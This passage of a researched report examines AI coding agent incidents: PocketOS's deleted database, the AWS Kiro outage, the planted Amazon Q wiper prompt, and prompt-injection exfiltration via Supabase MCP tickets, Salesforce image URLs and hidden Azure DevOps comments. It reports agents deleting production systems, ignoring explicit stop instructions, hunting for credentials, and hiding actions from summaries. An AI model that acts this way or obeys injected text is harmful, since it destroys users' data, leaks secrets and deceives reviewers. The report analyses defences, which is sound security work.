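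The agent's messages and tool calls from before the deletion would be better evidence, because it produced them without knowing the outcome. Crane's post includes the command and the agent's later explanation, but not the steps that led to the command. Researchers could also recreate the situation many times, changing one detail at a time, such as the wording of the rule, and count how often an agent deletes the volume.

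The written instructions did not prevent the call, whatever the reason for it. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement has to happen in the token system and the API. This seems right whether or not one believes the confession. He also cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode.

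Crane accuses Cursor of advertising protections that failed. The Daily WTF replies that Cursor promises less in its documentation than he suggests. For tools that other companies provide through MCP, Cursor's only protection is to ask the user for approval, and users can turn this off for a tool by adding it to a list. This defence doesn't fully apply to the incident, because the agent used curl and not Railway's MCP tools. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway recovered the data.

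### PocketOS's own part in the loss

Computing reports that many users on X blamed PocketOS. The Daily WTF made the most detailed case, saying that PocketOS had left a powerful token in plain text where an agent could find it and had relied on one company for both its database and its recent backups. It took the three-month-old copy as a sign that PocketOS had once kept backups somewhere else and then stopped.

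Crane wrote, reasonably, that he would never have stored the token if he had known it could delete volumes, and Railway has admitted that its process for creating tokens was unclear. But even the token he thought he had would have been worth protecting, because anyone who can change a company's domains can take its website offline.

Crane also argues that Railway should not have carried out such a request without a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approving the deletion by text message or email. The Daily WTF is sceptical because most cloud providers' APIs don't require this confirmation and treat a valid credential as proof that the caller intends the request. That assumption is much weaker when an agent can pick up a credential while looking for a way around an error. Typing the name would not help, because an agent can do that too.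 A message to a person's phone might have worked, but requiring one would break scripts that routinely delete volumes.

His defence is weakest on backups. Railway's documentation did contain the warning he quoted, even if he is right that it was easy to miss and that a copy deleted along with the original is hardly a backup. A weekly export to another provider, under a credential the agent could not find, would have limited the loss to a week of bookings at most, and PocketOS would not have had to wait for Railway to restore its data.

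## The AWS Cost Explorer outage and the dispute over its cause

Grigorev and Crane published detailed accounts of what their agents did, but the public accounts of an AWS outage in mid-December 2025 are short and conflicting. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a live system. They said the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service that customers used was down for about 13 hours. Amazon agrees that there was an outage and that AI tools were involved, but blames user error.

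The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Nobody has reported lost data, so the harm was probably smaller than at DataTalks.Club or PocketOS. But AWS normally requires a second person to approve such changes, and this one went through without that approval.

### What each side says

Four people described the December outage to the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon had also posted an internal review describing an outage of AWS's cost management features. The exact date is unknown, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives 15 December as an approximate date.

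Amazon responded in February 2026 with a post on its website, calling the outage "an extremely limited event" that affected one service in one of its 39 regions, the geographic areas where AWS groups its data centres. Amazon told The Decoder that this was one of two regions in mainland China. Computing, storage, databases and AI services were unaffected, and Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about the outage. It blamed "a misconfigured role", a set of permissions that somebody had set up wrongly, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. Amazon also said it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

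The two accounts conflict less than the tone of the rebuttal suggests. GeekWire points out that the Financial Times's original story already included Amazon's main defence.

| Point | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the outage | About 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Kiro's part | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | The involvement of AI tools was a coincidence |
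| Permissions | The agent had the same ones as its operator | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Second approval | Normally required, but not in this case | Mandatory peer review added afterwards |

Amazon's post doesn't mention a deletion, so the claim that Kiro decided to delete the environment rests on the unnamed sources, as does the 13-hour figure.

### How the agent came to have the power to delete

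The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Amazon says the engineer's permissions were too broad. If both are right, a mistake in setting up the engineer's access also let the agent delete a live system, though nobody had decided that an agent should be able to. AWS's access controls would have allowed Kiro's request, as they would the engineer's.

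Two-person sign-off should catch this kind of mistake. A second person must approve each change before it takes effect, so a single error or stolen account is not enough to cause damage. But this works only if the system refuses any change that lacks the second approval. Someone whose role can alter production directly can bypass the review, and so can an agent running under that role. Amazon later made peer review mandatory, which suggests that AWS's permissions had not enforced it before, at least for this kind of access.

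By default, Kiro also "requests authorization before taking any action", and users configure which actions it may take, according to an AWS statement in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. So someone had either allowed Kiro to act without requesting authorization or approved its request, and Amazon hasn't said which. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that in both outages the newspaper reported, engineers had "let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention". This fits the first explanation better, and it would mean that the only human approval was the decision to give Kiro the task.

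### Would a person have made the same mistake?

Amazon is right that the role would have let a person delete the same system. People make such mistakes, as the re:Post user and one of Railway's customers did, apparently without an agent. Ordinary automation can also do much more damage. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, according to Engadget.

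A person could also have deleted the environment, but my guess is that an engineer working by hand was less likely to, though nobody outside Amazon knows what the original problem was. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a reasonable way to fix a test system that nobody depends on. In production, it takes the service offline until the rebuild is finished, so an engineer would usually look for a smaller repair first. Grigorev's agent also gave up on smaller steps in favour of wholesale deletion. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. A fair comparison would need the rates of serious errors for people and for agents on similar changes, which a few incidents can't provide.

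"Coincidence" is harder to defend than "user error". If Kiro chose the deletion, as the sources say, its choice and the broad role were both causes of the outage. The service would have stayed up if either had been absent.

It is also unclear whether the error was made by the engineer who ran Kiro or by whoever set up the role. If the permissions were broader than expected, the engineer may not have known about them, and the mistake would then be mostly the fault of the people who manage access.

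Much of this argument about blame doesn't matter for preventing a repeat. A role with narrower permissions would have blocked the request whether Kiro or a person sent it. A required second approval would have given a colleague the chance to object, and a plan to delete and recreate a live environment is easier to question than the bare `terraform destroy` that Grigorev saw.

How agents compare with people matters in deciding how much access is safe. Companies rely on experienced engineers' judgement not to misuse any excess access, but an agent that inherits an engineer's role gets the same access without that judgement. If agents choose drastic repairs more often than people do, a role that is acceptable for an engineer is too broad for that engineer's agent, and AWS also lacked a separate, narrower role for Kiro.

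Companies routinely add safeguards after human mistakes, so The Decoder makes a weak objection when it argues that adding them only after the incidents "sits uneasily" with Amazon's claim of simple user error. It matters more what Amazon means by "mandatory peer review for production access", which it doesn't specify in its post. A colleague who reviews each change would see a planned deletion. But if colleagues only review whether an engineer should have access, one approval would still cover everything the engineer's agent did afterwards.

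### The second reported incident

Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times about a second outage, which involved Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. This outage is separate from the incident in which an outsider planted destructive instructions in the same product. "We've already seen at least two production outages," the senior AWS employee said, calling them "small but entirely foreseeable". The Decoder dates the second outage only to "recent months", while The Standard puts both in December.

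According to the Financial Times, Amazon acknowledged a second incident but said it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its post, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. These statements are compatible, but in its statement to The Decoder, AWS described only one event and then said it had added safeguards "following these events". The plural may just be loose wording.

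Amazon has confirmed that an incident occurred, but the claims that Amazon Q Developer played a role and that no human intervened come from unnamed employees. It is impossible to tell whether the same controls were missing without knowing what the tool did or what access it had.

### Disputed review rules in the retail business

A similar argument broke out in March 2026 over Amazon's online shop, which is separate from AWS. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. The Financial Times had seen two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but the second left this out.

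News outlets reported two new sets of rules, both from internal material:

- Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relies on the Financial Times.
- A 90-day "code safety reset" would cover 335 of the shop's most important systems. Engineers would have to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it, according to NDTV, which cites Business Insider.

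The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the reset as a temporary way to add "controlled friction" while Amazon works on longer-term safeguards.

In a second post on its website, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. This contradicts the report about senior sign-off, but not necessarily the reset, which may apply to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Both sets of rules concern the retail business, so neither is evidence of how AWS now controls Kiro. The only new review rule that Amazon has confirmed is AWS's peer review for production access.

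Amazon also said that only one of the retail outages involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The outage happened even though a person was making the decisions, and a second reviewer who trusted the same wiki might have agreed with the change. Amazon explained that its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have", which is a problem of blast radius.

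Reviews also take time and attention. Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week, according to Engadget, which probably means more AI-assisted changes to check. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan also cites, nearly 30% of senior engineers said fixing AI output took up most of the time it had saved them. A sign-off rule would give senior engineers more work, and a rushed second approval may add little to the first.

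### Giving agents their own permissions

Kiro's own team has since described a more cautious arrangement. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) explains how an agent investigates alarms in the systems behind Kiro. Its access to AWS accounts is read-only, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. After an alarm at 2:33 one Sunday morning, it posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on duty decided what to do. An agent with this access could recommend deleting and recreating an environment, but its AWS credentials would not allow the deletion.

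In December 2026, AWS previewed a feature that gives each agent its own identity. Previously, several programs often shared one role (林, 2026, *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*). The new credentials are short-lived, and one type lasts at most an hour. This limits how long a thief could use a stolen credential, but an agent could still delete something by mistake well within an hour.

AWS says an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for", according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). By the Financial Times's account, Kiro already met that standard in December 2025, because it had the same access as the engineer. KBY Technologies warns that an agent running under a broad role inherits that role's access, whatever identity the agent has. A separate identity allows an agent to have less access than its operator, but someone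 still has to decide which permissions to leave out.

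## Destructive instructions planted in the Amazon Q coding assistant

In July 2025, an attacker tried to make Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's AI coding assistant, delete its users' files and cloud systems by adding a prompt to it. AWS sent the prompt to customers in an official release. In the incidents at DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and AWS, the agents were working on something a person had asked for, but these customers had approved only the installation of the assistant, perhaps months earlier. The command meant to start the agent contained an error, so the agent deleted nothing.

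### What installing an extension approves

Many developers use Amazon Q as an extension, or add-on, for VS Code. An extension has the same permissions as the editor, according to VS Code's *Extension runtime security*, so it can change files, send data over the internet and start other programs. When someone first installs an extension from an outside publisher, VS Code asks whether they trust that publisher. If automatic updates are on, VS Code installs later versions without asking again. In effect, the user approves whatever the publisher ships in future, including code added by anyone who breaks into its release process.

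VS Code also asks users whether they trust a project folder, and it disables agents in folders they don't trust. But VS Code's *Workspace Trust* warns that a malicious extension can ignore this restriction.

### From a build token to a public release

The extension's source code is public on GitHub, where outsiders can propose changes. AWS's build service, CodeBuild, automatically built proposed changes, using a token that gave it access to the code. AWS (2025) explains in a bulletin about CodeBuild that a malicious proposal could extract this token during the build. The token could also write to the repository, which let the attacker add code directly. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls the token "inappropriately scoped". As at PocketOS, a credential stored for a limited job could do much more.

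Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieces together the sequence from GitHub's public records:

| Time in July 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 | The attacker adds the prompt to the repository |
| 13 July, 20:30 | The attacker changes the packaging script so that public releases will include the prompt |
| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 |
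| 18 July, 23:21 | AWS removes the change to the packaging script |
| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0 without the malicious code |
| 23 July, 14:02 | The news site 404 Media reports the attack |

The malicious code was in the repository for four days before the release of version 1.84.0, which was then the newest version for about 31 hours. The packaging script added the code only to builds meant for the public, so AWS's tests would not have included it. AWS acted after security researchers reported a problem, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). AWS published its bulletin nearly five days after the clean release and about 11 hours after 404 Media's story.

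AWS replaced the stolen token and withdrew version 1.84.0. It made tokens harder to extract from CodeBuild, and advised customers not to automatically build changes proposed by strangers and to remove write permissions that builds don't need. Researchers later demonstrated a similar weakness in other AWS repositories. AWS (2026) reports that it fixed that weakness, checked all its open-source projects and found that nobody else had exploited it.

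Security specialists wanted a fuller explanation of the original attack. In The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury asks which other repositories the token could reach and which of the attacker's traces AWS had GitHub delete. Matt Moore of security company Chainguard argues in the same article that "AI wasn't the problem" and that this was an ordinary credential leak. That fairly describes how the attacker got in, but the prompt also needed an agent on the victim's machine that could act without asking, which ordinary malware doesn't need.

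### Why the agent never started

The planted prompt began with an instruction to "clean a system to a near-factory state", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The agent was to delete local files and cloud resources and continue until it had finished. The cloud targets were file stores, servers and user accounts, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025).

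The extension was supposed to pass this prompt to Amazon Q's separate command-line program, with settings that allowed every tool and turned off questions to the user. The attacker would therefore have chosen the permission mode, so users who carefully approved each command in their own sessions would have had no more protection than those who approved everything.

AWS found that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running. *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), specifies that the added code did run when the extension started, but its call to the command-line program failed because of the error.

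The attacker told 404 Media that the error was deliberate, and that the aim was to expose Amazon's "AI security theater" with "a wiper designed to be defective" and see whether the company would admit its poor security. This is plausible, since someone with the same access could have quietly installed a back door instead of planting such a conspicuous prompt. But an attacker whose code had failed might make the same claim, and no public evidence settles the matter. Either way, it was a near miss, because AWS's release process let the prompt through and would have let a correct command through just as easily.

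AWS said that no customer resources were affected, based on its finding that the code could not start the agent. The NVD entry gives the same explanation, and no customer is known to have lost anything. Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, objected that the company couldn't know whether customers were affected, because the prompt told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the victim's own computer. Quinn is right that AWS could not inspect those computers, but its conclusion did not depend on inspecting them.

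### What a working command could have done

On a computer with live cloud credentials, a working version could have started deleting cloud resources soon after the developer opened the editor. The agent could have used the developer's saved login to list the account's resources and then delete them. AWS would have received valid requests from a known user. The damage would have depended on that user's role:

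- With no cloud login, or a read-only one, the developer could have lost local files but nothing in the cloud.
- A login confined to staging would have exposed the staging systems, and more if the agent had gone looking for other credentials, as the one at PocketOS did.
- An administrator's login would have exposed production and any backups in the same account. Deleting user accounts could also have locked out the colleagues who would normally repair the damage.

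The developer might not have noticed anything until files or services disappeared, since they hadn't asked the agent to do anything and had no reason to watch it. Deletion protection would have slowed an agent with an administrator's login but not stopped it.

The number of people this would have affected is hard to estimate because AWS hasn't said how many received version 1.84.0. The extension had more than 964,000 installations, but that is the total since its launch. The attack also required the command-line program, a working login to it and a model that would carry out the prompt. If one in a thousand installations had met all these conditions, the agent would have run on about 960 computers.

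The model might well have refused the planted instructions. A month later, attackers used coding agents to search the computers of people who had installed Nx, a popular tool for building software. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests and that Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. An order to wipe a computer is more obviously harmful than a file search, so the model would probably have refused it more often, but a refusal rate well short of 100% would still have left many victims.

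Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns that a widely distributed agent can fail in many places at once, so the usual assumption that failures are independent does not hold. The deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS each began in one company's account, but one bad release of Amazon Q could have caused separate losses at hundreds of companies on the same day. Matsuoka found no public case, up to August 2026, in which a dormant instruction spread widely and then caused coordinated destruction when triggered.

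### Commands that ran without confirmation

Amazon Q had other weaknesses that summer, which involved commands it considered too harmless to need approval. Security researchers found that malicious instructions in a file could exploit them, and AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin from October, lists three problems:

| Product | What could happen without a confirmation prompt | Fix |
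|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Ordinary commands for searching files or printing text could run an attacker's code | 17 July 2025: the commands require confirmation |
| Amazon Q | Network lookups could carry information out of the computer | 29 July 2025: the commands require confirmation |
| Kiro | Changes to settings files could lead to an attacker's code running | 1 August 2025: the changes require confirmation in Supervised mode |

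The attacks that used file searches worked only if the user had an open chat session and directed the agent to the malicious file. Those that used network lookups worked only if the developer accepted a suggestion that contained the command.

Exempting harmless commands from approval spares users needless prompts, but a command's name doesn't determine its effect. A search tool may be able to start another program, and a request for an internet address can contain a secret in the address. The fixes require approval for these particular commands, but a user who sees a familiar search command may approve it without noticing the unusual part. AWS's bulletin says invisible characters could disguise some of the commands, which would have made them even harder to check. In Kiro, the new confirmation applies only in Supervised mode, so Autopilot users don't get it.

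### Opening a project folder

In April 2026, Wiz found a flaw in Amazon Q that could expose a developer's AWS credentials. A project folder can contain a settings file that lists MCP servers and the commands that start them. According to Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution*, Amazon Q read this file and ran the commands as soon as someone opened the folder and activated the assistant. Whoever wrote the project could therefore run any program on the developer's computer.

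Amazon Q also passed on the developer's entire environment, a set of values that often includes cloud credentials and other keys. In Wiz's demonstration, a program in a test project used the developer's AWS login to look up the identity behind it and send the result to another computer. An attacker could instead have stolen the credentials or created new accounts for later use. The surrounding software started the program without involving the model, so safety training or a better prompt would have made no difference.

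Wiz and AWS disagree about what the user had to approve. Wiz writes that there was no consent prompt and that Amazon Q did not check whether the user trusted the folder. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says the attack required the user to trust the folder when prompted. The Hacker News (2026), which gives the flaw's severity as 8.5 out of 10, also includes this step. Declining to trust an unfamiliar project would have protected a developer if AWS is right, but not if Wiz is.

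Even on AWS's account, the approval was poorly informed. A developer who trusts a folder probably expects to read and edit its code, and nothing told them that Amazon Q would start a particular program with their cloud login. Claude Code's dialog at least lists a folder's permission rules before users accept them, so they can see what they are approving.

Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April, and AWS deployed a fix on 12 May. Amazon Q now shows a warning about MCP servers from a project folder and lets the user inspect and reject the command. AWS's June bulletin also covers a second flaw, CVE-2026-12958, in which a disguised link in a project could point to files outside the trusted folder. AWS has fixed this too, and most installations update automatically. Wiz also recommends giving each program only the parts of the environment it needs, which would limit the damage from a mistaken approval.

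Wiz lists similar flaws in Claude Code and the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf. It also lists two from 2020 and 2021, before coding agents were common, in VS Code and one of its extensions. Agents make this old problem worse by giving projects more settings that can start programs, often on computers already logged in to a cloud account.

### Coding agents in the Nx attack

The attackers who targeted Nx did start agents on their victims' computers. On 26 August 2025, they used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx, which is installed about 6 million times a week. These versions were available for about four hours, according to *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account (Strumpflohner, 2025). Installing one ran a script that collected passwords and tokens and published them on GitHub under the victim's own account. The script also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, ran any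 it found with permission prompts turned off, and instructed them to search for sensitive files.

More than 1,700 users had secrets exposed, but the agents contributed little to this, according to Wiz. About half the victims had at least one of the three agents installed. Some agents were not set up properly, some refused and others searched the wrong folder, so they helped to extract data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the 20,000 files that leaked this way, compared with more than 2,000 from the whole attack. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* concludes that the attackers would have done better to write and test ordinary code in advance. That was reasonable given the agents available in 2025, but agents have improved a great deal since, and a similar search today would probably find more.

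At least one company hit by the attack suffered the kind of cloud destruction that the Amazon Q prompt was written to cause. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, malicious code stole an employee's GitHub token after the employee's code editor updated its Nx plugin. Intruders used the token to find a more powerful GitHub credential, which let them take on an AWS role meant for automated deployments. That role could create other roles, so they used it to give themselves administrator access. Within three days of the plugin update, they had copied files out of the company's storage and shut down production servers and databases. The malware had also prompted an AI tool on the employee's computer to search for files, but the token theft didn't depend on that tool.

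Responders were slow to cancel the stolen credentials. GitHub took down the published secrets, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours later, according to Wiz. Nx stopped using stored tokens to publish its packages and now requires a person to approve each release using two-factor authentication.

In May 2026, attackers got a malicious version of Nx's VS Code extension into the editor's marketplace. Nx says it was available for only 39 minutes, but automatic updates helped it spread, and Nx counted about 6,000 activations. *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that GitHub lost about 3,800 of its internal code repositories after a malicious extension infected an employee's device. GitHub did not name the extension, but Nx's chief executive said Nx was working with GitHub on the effects of the malicious Nx release.

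VS Code now waits two hours before automatically installing new versions of most extensions, according to OffSeq's *VS code forces 2 hour cool down for most integrations*. Some trusted publishers, including Microsoft and OpenAI, are exempt, and users can still update manually right away. A two-hour delay would have outlasted the 39 minutes that the malicious Nx extension was available. It would have done much less against version 1.84.0 of Amazon Q, which AWS took 31 hours to replace.

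## Database records copied out through a support ticket

In July 2025, the security company General Analysis showed that a customer could extract secrets from a company's database by filing a support ticket. The customer writes instructions into the ticket, a developer later asks an AI agent to list recent tickets, and the agent carries out the instructions. The attacker needs only the ability to file a ticket, whereas the Amazon Q attacker needed a stolen token and a way into a software release. The attack was a demonstration, so no real customer lost data.

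### Which credential each step used

The database ran on Supabase, a cloud database service. A company can keep every customer's tickets in one table and separate them with row-level security, which checks each row against a rule about who is asking. A customer who requests all the tickets then gets only their own. Supabase also issues a credential called `service_role`, which bypasses these rules, for trusted software that needs everyone's records.

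The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the researchers' description of the setup. The developer used the coding agent Cursor, which reached the database through Supabase's MCP server with `service_role` access. The data moved as follows:

| Step | What happens | Credential used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker files a ticket containing instructions | The customer's ordinary access |
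| 2 | A developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets | None |
| 3 | The agent queries the support messages and receives the ticket's text | `service_role` |
| 4 | The agent follows the instructions and reads a private table, `integration_tokens` | `service_role` |
| 5 | The agent adds the table's contents to the ticket as a new message | `service_role` |
| 6 | The attacker opens the ticket and reads the message | The customer's ordinary access |

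Row-level security would have blocked a direct request from the attacker for the private table. It didn't apply in step 4 because the request used `service_role`. It did apply in step 6, but it allowed the read, as designed, because customers may read the messages on their own tickets. Judging by its name, the private table held credentials for other services, so the leak could have given the attacker access to those services too.

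In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase denies that MCP bypasses row-level security, but accepts that the server had higher privileges in this case. The dispute is mostly about wording, since the rules stayed on and the agent's credential was exempt from them.

The developer's one request led to three database calls. Supabase says most hosts, including Cursor, ask the user to approve each call. But Supabase's MCP server has a single tool, `execute_sql`, for running any query, according to its documentation. A developer who had chosen "always allow" for this tool so the agent could list tickets would also have allowed the agent to read the tokens and write them into the ticket. To catch the leak, a developer who was asked each time would have had to read the query and notice a table unrelated to support. Supabase recommends keeping these prompts on, but warns that people tire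 of them and that part of a query may be off the screen.

### Why the agent followed a customer's instructions

The attack is an indirect prompt injection. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, but language models have no equally dependable separation. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything a model receives is joined into one sequence of text, and that models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source. The developer's request and the customer's ticket therefore reach the model in the same form.

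Security engineers call the resulting failure a confused deputy. The deputy is a program, and someone with less authority tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that translates code, which was allowed to write to files in a protected folder. A user who had no right to change the billing file in that folder told the compiler to save its output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

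PolicyLayer's *Confused Deputy* applies the idea to MCP servers that hold broad credentials and don't pass on the identity of the person behind a request. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent used the company's authority to do what a customer wanted. The database received three requests from `service_role`, and nothing in them showed that two originated in a ticket. To prevent this, the agent would have to run any query prompted by the ticket with the customer's permissions. That is difficult because a model doesn't reliably track which sentence led to which call.

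### Removing one condition at a time

Three weeks before he wrote about the demonstration, Willison had named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker can write.
- It can send data to somewhere the attacker can see.

Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and argues that removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft. Users often create it by accident when they connect several MCP servers, but Supabase's server met all three by itself. Supabase offered a partial remedy for each condition.

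The agent would have had nothing to leak without access to private data. Supabase lets customers limit the server to one project, but this wouldn't have helped, because the tickets and the tokens were in the same database. A credential that couldn't read the token table would have protected the tokens. The agent could still have copied other customers' tickets into the attacker's ticket, since it needs to read tickets to list them. Supabase's firmest advice is to connect agents to a development database or anonymised records, and never directly to production data. That would have stopped the leak, but the developer would have needed another way to read the real tickets. Supabase acknowledges that many people who build software with AI have no staging system and work directly on production.

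A company can't remove untrusted content when the task is to read what customers write, but it can keep that content away from the agent that can read secrets. Tansive, which develops access controls for agents, replayed the attack using separate roles. The role that could read the tokens couldn't query the tables containing users' data, so the malicious ticket never reached it. For companies that run the whole system themselves, Supabase recommends a more thorough separation called CaMeL. One model reads untrusted text but can't act, and another, which doesn't read that text, decides what to do. A malicious ticket might then distort the summary the developer sees, but it shouldn't be able to make the agent open another table.

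Supabase's own server has a weaker protection against untrusted content. It surrounds query results with a warning not to follow instructions inside them. Supabase tested this on less capable models, which are easier to fool, and also tried classifiers that look for dangerous text. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each malicious ticket had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who filed 14 would have about an even chance of at least one success. Newer models resist injection much better. None of 720 attempts succeeded in a July 2026 test commissioned by Anthropic, though Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a request for more independent confirmation.

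The remaining condition is a way to send data out. Supabase's read-only mode would have blocked the one General Analysis used, because in this mode the server runs queries as a database user that cannot make changes, and step 5 fails. But the agent can still read the tokens and could send them out through another tool. Supabase wrote that prompt injection "remains the number one concern" even in read-only mode.

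Supabase gives the example of a hidden instruction to display users' personal data. By itself, this only puts the data on the developer's screen, and the developer may be allowed to see it. It becomes exfiltration if the host also sends the data elsewhere, which it can do just by loading an image from the internet. To load the image, the host sends its web address to a server, and that address can contain stolen text. In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security used this method against Agentforce, an AI agent from the business software company Salesforce. They put instructions in a form for potential customers. When a Salesforce user asked the agent about that entry, its answer included an image whose web address contained other people's email addresses. Salesforce normally blocked images from unknown sites, but the researchers bought an expired domain that was still on its list of trusted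 sites.

Even a tool that only reads web pages can leak information. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed this with Claude's web tool, which couldn't visit an address the model had made up but could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul's website had links for each letter of the alphabet and instructions for the agent to find its user's profile by following them. The sequence of visits spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

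Read-only access therefore limits damage to the database, but it prevents exfiltration only if the agent has no other way to send data out. Cursor can also run shell commands, which could send a web request unless something blocks them. The read-only restriction may also fail. Datadog found that a Postgres MCP server that was supposed to be read-only let an agent run arbitrary database commands.

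Customers also have to turn these protections on. By July 2026, Supabase ran a hosted version of its MCP server, and users could set read-only mode and the one-project limit in the web address they give their agent. Supabase recommends both settings and includes them in the address that users copy from its dashboard, but the basic example in the server's documentation omits them. An agent connected with the example address can change data and reach every project in the organisation.

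### A hidden comment in Azure DevOps

A year after the Supabase demonstration, researchers at Manifold Security disclosed a similar attack on Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service where companies store code and manage software releases. An attacker with access to one project opens a pull request (a proposed code change) and puts instructions in an HTML comment in its description. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) explains that the website doesn't show such comments to human reviewers, but the MCP server passes them to the agent.

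A reviewer then asks an agent to look at the pull request. In the demonstration, the agent started a production release in a different project, opened a confidential page there and posted its contents in a comment that the attacker could read. *Invisible Ink* (2026), a post by the security company Secure.com, adds that the hidden text also told the agent to approve the pull request and leave these actions out of its summary. Manifold made the attack work with Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Neither account of the research names the models or the permission settings, so it is unclear whether the result conflicts with Anthropic's test that month.

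The agent did all of this with the reviewer's own login, which was subject to the access rules, unlike the `service_role` credential at Supabase. Azure DevOps checked each request against the reviewer's permissions and correctly allowed it, so enforcing per-user rules doesn't by itself solve the confused deputy problem. The attacker can exploit any access the reviewer has that they lack, and a reviewer is often a senior engineer with access to many projects.

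Limiting the agent to one project would have worked much better against the Azure attack than against the Supabase one. The Azure attacker could already see the project that contained the pull request, so an agent confined to it could have revealed little to them. The Supabase attacker could see only their own tickets, so an agent confined to that one database could still have leaked valuable data. *Invisible Ink* recommends limiting agents to one project. It also recommends removing the tools for starting releases, reading internal pages and posting comments from any agent that reviews code. An agent that can't post comments could still report to the reviewer, who would then have to post them by hand.

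Microsoft had already built a defence called spotlighting, which, like Supabase's warnings, marks untrusted text so that a model can more easily tell it from instructions. Microsoft used it for the tools that return internal pages and release output, but not for the one that returns pull request descriptions. Extending it to that tool would make the attack harder, though the researchers don't expect it to remove the risk. According to *Invisible Ink*, Microsoft acknowledged the report but had not released a fix by 22 July.

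Some companies run an AI review automatically on every pull request. The attacker then doesn't have to wait for someone to request one, and nobody may be watching when the agent opens a second project. This would still appear in a log of the agent's tool calls, and opening an unrelated project during a code review is unusual enough to justify an alert.

### Closing a ticket and dropping a table

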